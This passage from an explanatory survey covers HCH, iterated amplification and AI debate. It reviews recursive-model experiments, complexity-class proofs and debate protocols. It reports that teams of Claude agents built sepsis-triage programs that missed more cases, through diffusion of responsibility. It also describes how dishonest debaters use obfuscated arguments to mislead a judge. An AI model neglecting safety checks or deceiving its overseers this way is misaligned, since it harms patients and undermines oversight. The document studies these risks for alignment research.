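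One of their tests, OOLONG-Pairs, has questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an answer loses points for both missing and wrong entries. The table gives the score and average cost per question for two models. The GPT-5 system used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for calls below the top level.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.05) |
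| Code, but no further calls | 43.9 ($0.69) | 17.3 ($1.77) |
| One level of calls | 58.0 ($0.33) | 23.1 ($1.02) |
| Two levels | 65.5 ($0.33) | 19.0 ($1.61) |
| Three levels | 76.0 ($0.39) | 21.1 ($1.67) |

Every extra level helped GPT-5, and the deepest version cost about two and a half times as much as the model alone. This is good evidence that an approximation to HCH can be competitive on this kind of task. Adding a second level made Qwen3-Coder's results worse, and its score on a simpler version of the test fell from 48 to 26. Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the code it writes, which nested calls repeat at deeper levels. Extra levels seem to help only when the model is already fairly reliable at each level.

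They also measured how much the score depends on who finds the decomposition. On LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% when it could divide the work itself, and 65.6% when the researchers added hints about how to divide it. In mathematics, letting the model find its own decomposition cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%, while the hints raised it to 32.0%. So the model could often carry out a good decomposition that it had failed to find, which is a problem for methods that need the strong version.

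None of this is iterated amplification, because no model learns to give the tree's answer without using the tree. In one experiment that comes fairly close, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of a much larger model working recursively, and the small model's scores rose by a median of 28% across four unrelated tasks. But it learned to use recursion better. For amplification, it would need to learn to give the recursion's answers directly, then serve as the starting point for another round.

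Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each call needs exponentially less text in view than ordinary step-by-step reasoning would. This does not settle whether hard problems can be usefully split. The proof splits them into bookkeeping questions about single moments in a computer's operation, which a person could answer without understanding the problem, and it may need an exponentially deep tree. The experiments covered logic puzzles and Go on a 4×4 board, and the models learned from worked examples that already contained the decomposition.

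Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found that limiting each worker's context can help. They compared a model given all the previous work with one given only its current subtask. With enough training data, limiting the context helped little on problems like those in training. On longer problems, the model with the limited context stayed accurate, while the other model's accuracy collapsed because it had learned shortcuts such as copying a nearby number that happened to match the answer. Limiting context works when the right answer to a subtask depends only on the text of that subtask, as it does in nested arithmetic. In Ought's film reviews, the right answer often depended on the rest of the review, so limiting the context caused mistakes.

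### Whether these trials can leave alignment aside

Shimi advises against judging Ought's experiments by what they show about HCH's alignment, because the perspective behind them assumes that HCH is aligned. This is sensible for the film reviews, since poor recall doesn't show that H has bad values. The advice works less well for approximations in general, because dividing the work can change how a system handles safety.

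Meyerson and colleagues expect dividing work among calls to make systems safer, because calls that have narrow tasks and see little of the world are easier to audit and have less opportunity to collude. This is a plausible defence against deliberate misbehaviour. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied a different danger, in which every agent cooperates but the team still acts less safely than one agent would.

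Their team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the task among the coders, who did not communicate directly with each other. In one task, the team built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases in the test set costs at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the program had to either miss too many cases or exceed the cost limit.

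Programs built by teams caught fewer cases than those built by one agent, by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 and 1 for two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, teams scored 3 to 17 points lower on safety than single agents. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the first task and the smallest on the second, so a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

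Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to fix problems they found outside their own part. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much less clear for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it.

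HCH also has the same mind at every point in the tree, copies that see only their own part, and no contact between branches. Giving every copy good values may therefore not be enough to give the tree good values. A copy in weak HCH may be worse off than one of these coders, who could at least open the shared files and run the whole program.

The experiment doesn't show that HCH would be unsafe, because the two also differ in important ways. The manager handed out the work and could not edit the result, whereas H at the top of the tree receives the answers and writes the final one. H can also ask a copy whether the combined plan is safe. The agents were Claude models trained to follow instructions closely, and they may be more inclined than a worried human to stay within an assigned task. The experiment also took a single agent's choice as its standard of good behaviour, on tasks designed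 to force a conflict between safety and cost.

Someone in the tree has to be responsible for the whole answer and see enough of it to notice when the parts add up to something harmful, and anyone building an approximation can check for this. One agent can fill this role for a sepsis program, but for a plan that took a billion person-days to write, the safety check would itself have to be split among copies who each see only a part.

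## Judging what HCH can compute

A proof can cover every question of a given kind, while a trial covers only one system on one set of tasks. The proofs about HCH replace H with an algorithm, usually one that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. The theorems therefore apply to people only if people meet the assumptions made about the algorithm.

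*Epistemology of HCH* suggests that a "reasonable" H is as hard to formalise as good judgment. If so, the gap between the algorithm and a person may never close. The algorithm replaces reasonableness with a much simpler standard, which is to follow whatever strategy the proof prescribes, however tedious, and never make a mistake. So the theorems describe what the tree could do if every H in it followed instructions perfectly.

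### A tree that evaluates a formula

One example is the claim "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y can each be true or false. The formula holds exactly when x and y differ. H asks one copy about the case where x is true and another about the case where x is false. Each of them asks two more copies, one for each value of y, and these evaluate the formula. Counting H, this takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 copies.

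Each copy in the middle row needs one "yes" from below and gets it, because some value of y always differs from x. H needs a "yes" from both middle copies, gets both, and returns true. Swapping the quantifiers changes the claim to "there is a y such that for every x, the formula holds." Each middle copy now has a fixed y and needs a "yes" for both values of x, but gets only one, so the tree returns false.

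With n variables the tree has 2^(n+1) − 1 copies, or about 2.25 quadrillion for 50 variables. Each of those copies only has to read the formula and at most 50 truth values, then work for about a minute. The tree can handle any formula of this kind with very simple workers, but nobody could run a tree this large. When someone says that HCH "can" solve a problem, it's worth asking whether they mean that the tree could solve it in principle or that someone could actually run the tree.

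Quantified formulas matter because deciding whether they are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An algorithm can work through the 50-variable tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch.

### Debate and HCH by complexity class

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate over polynomially many moves gives the right answer. In the formula example, one debater picks each y to make the formula true, and the other picks each x to make it false. The judge then checks the result, so the debate takes fifty moves and one check instead of the quadrillions of copies.

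The judge may not have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed that for essentially the same class of problems, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. For example, if the answer depends on a circuit with 2^20 (about a million) logic gates, one debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other uses 20 bits to name a gate whose value is wrong. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's value and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits.

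Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no errors. Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy and don't expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They expected amplification to be about as powerful as debate, because recursion of polynomial depth can also solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger showed that HCH can compute more if its depth is unlimited. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* considers a model trained to imitate H, where H can consult the model. A perfectly trained model M satisfies M(Q) = H(Q, M), which is the defining equation of HCH. Hubinger says that a proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. Consulting the model doesn't count toward H's running time,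 and the model can be as powerful as necessary.

His first proof uses a chain of copies to show that weak HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. H receives a snapshot of a computer's memory, carries out one step of the program, and asks a copy to continue. The last copy sees the program halt, and its answer is passed back up the chain. The proof requires the snapshot to be small enough for H to read, which PSPACE's limit on memory guarantees.

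A program that runs for exponentially many steps can fill more memory than H could read. In *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger avoids this problem by having H ask about one memory cell at a time. The contents of cell j at step i depend on a few facts about step i − 1, so H asks for those. The step numbers are enormous, but H can write them down, since a hundred-digit number fits on two lines. This raises the power of weak HCH to EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, some of which provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

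Written out as a tree, Hubinger's strategy needs far more copies than the formula example, with more than 2^100 for a program that runs for just 100 steps. Almost all of them repeat work done elsewhere, because the tree contains only about ten thousand different questions. A trained model that had learned the answers would avoid the repetition, but the number of different questions still grows exponentially for the hardest problems in EXP.

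Strong HCH is even more powerful because it can run any program that eventually halts. H can pass on a reference to a text too long to read, so each copy can look up the one cell it needs, change it, and pass the reference along.

| Proposal | Class it reaches | Problems in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating H alone | P | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Debate | PSPACE | Solvable with polynomial memory |
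| Weak HCH | EXP | Solvable in exponential time |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A "yes" has a proof that takes at most exponential time to check |
| Strong HCH | R | Solvable by some program that always halts |

In cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what was said afterwards. These results are lower bounds, so any of the proposals might be able to solve harder problems. A higher rank also doesn't mean that a proposal is safer or more useful. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that a high rank may even be bad news, because nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice. Nobody can therefore build the optimal models in these proofs, and safety arguments that assume optimal models don't cover the ones people will build. Hubinger accepted most of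 this but thought it only meant that the proposals need guarantees that hold for models that are less than optimal.

Another commenter pointed out that P poorly describes what a person can compute. A person can solve small instances of problems thought to lie outside P, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while a person with an hour can do only a fixed amount of work.

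### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Hubinger's proofs assume that a machine satisfying the defining equation exists. Abram Demski's model of HCH, the bounded reflective oracle, shows how a machine can answer questions about itself without contradiction.

A reflective oracle takes a probability p and a program that may use random numbers and query the oracle. It answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it can answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite "yes" makes it output 0 and a definite "no" makes it output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle flips a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly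 half the time, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Without further limits, such an oracle could report the result of any computation, however long, far more than an H with an hour per question could do. Demski therefore limits how long each program can run and how large a tree of calls it can set off, much as a realistic HCH would limit H's time and number of questions. Limiting each call separately isn't enough. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that runs another program for a while and, if it hasn't finished, queries the oracle for the result of running it with exponentially more time. Each call stays within its own limit, but the chain can simulate any program that halts. The solution there is one limit that applies to every call in the chain.

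Randomising ensures that there is a consistent set of answers, but there may be more than one. Take a program that asks whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does what the oracle predicts. The oracle can correctly answer "yes", answer "no" or flip a coin. Christiano conceded that HCH has the same problem when the questions don't shrink. One of cousin_it's examples was an HCH irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Each copy would believe this because the next one did. Hubinger's proofs avoid the problem because each question concerns an earlier step, or a program one step closer to halting. They don't show that HCH avoids it when H asks whatever comes to mind.

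Demski used the model to compare HCH with logical induction, a theory of how to form beliefs about mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. A logical inductor works like a betting market, in which traders bet on claims and the prices are its beliefs. No trader with an efficient strategy can keep making money from it while risking only a limited amount. As a result, a logical inductor provably trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones, so it has a reason to endorse its own further thinking.

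HCH has no such guarantee by default. It amplifies a person as they are at one moment, and H doesn't learn better ways of using the tree from one question to the next. Demski wondered whether it would help to assume that H, on reflection, eventually notices and corrects every Dutch book against HCH that an efficient algorithm could find. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and someone who would accept one has inconsistent beliefs. Demski hoped that this assumption might give amplification a similar kind of self-trust, but he didn't prove it. It is also a lot to assume about a person, given how unreliable human reasoning is.

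### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

These theorems differ most from practice in assuming unlimited computing power. In PSPACE debates, the honest debater always knows which part of a false argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that this often fails in debates between people. They tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges, and found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. They found no way to stop what they call obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that a long argument is wrong somewhere but neither can find the faulty step.

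Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long, has any prime factors. The honest debater says it does, because a reliable test shows it isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without getting much closer to factoring the number, which is believed to be infeasible. If the judge asks where the mistake is, the honest debater can only say there must be one. The dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the test is reliable.

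Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that checking a primality test is much easier than searching for factors. The physics questions worried them more. They constructed obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and couldn't distinguish them from honest ones. Their method is to choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each with less than half of the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to reach the right verdict.

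Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly the class where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check in polynomial time using random numbers. MA is far below NEXP. They think iterated amplification may face the same limit. If H splits the factoring question at X, a model that can determine that the number isn't prime still can't answer either half, so H has nothing to combine. The ideal HCH avoids this problem because its tree is large enough to check every possible factor.

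### Arguments that survive small errors

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the flaw. The prover splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a probability for each and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The prover earns points for correctly identifying the direction of an error, in proportion to the error's size.

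Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so a prover who can't locate the flaw gains very little.

An honest prover can win only if the question can be split so that the prover can answer every subquestion and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion goes with the majority, then ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable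 studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion.

The protocol doesn't need stability to catch a dishonest prover, so when every available argument is unstable, it rejects true claims as well as false ones. The guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, and the bound on this extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is over a billion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

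Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her and the majority decides. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one. If she says only 50 papers support her, a single false claim could change the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

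Over d levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and ρ = 4, this is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so over 300 repetitions he would catch a lie more than 99% of the time. The full tree has 99^3 = 970,299 claims at the bottom. Honesty is also the best strategy on each question, whatever the other debater does. This is a stronger guarantee than that of prover-estimator debate.

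These protocols don't help with the mathematical conjecture that follows from lemmas A, B and C. The proof needs every lemma, so one mistake anywhere can ruin it, and ρ is 3. Bob then needs on the order of 3^d debates to find a mistake, which saves no work because the tree has 3^d claims at the bottom. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers can't find a flaw with substantially fewer than ρ^d questions. To do better, researchers would have to assume something more about how people judge.

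### Errors by the judge

Everything above also assumes that the person at the bottom of the tree answers correctly. Asking the same question several times makes random mistakes manageable, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's biases can produce systematic errors.

Geoffrey Irving proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, can then choose up to that fraction of the questions and replace the human answers to them with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives these replacements. When Bob's set includes a step she needs, she has to find an argument that avoids it.

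The fraction depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that are almost all in that 1%. Irving acknowledged this and was unsure what would happen with debaters of limited power. A commenter asked how to measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. The reply was that larger and more expert teams could provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little. The second method finds roughly the highest ε at which the system still makes progress, but people's real error rate could be higher than that.

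Two papers from 2026 question other parts of the set-up. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods may fail on loosely defined research tasks because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. Li and colleagues' protocol, for instance, requires both sides to agree on a rule for combining subclaims before they start. If that rule were a majority vote, it would count ten papers based on the same faulty dataset as ten separate pieces of support.

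*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that the theory generally assumes an AI that can already solve the problem, and argues that it should centre on learning. This objection is especially strong for iterated amplification, which begins with a model that can do no more than H alone. Hubinger's theorems assume a perfectly trained model and do not establish how many rounds of training it would take to get near one.
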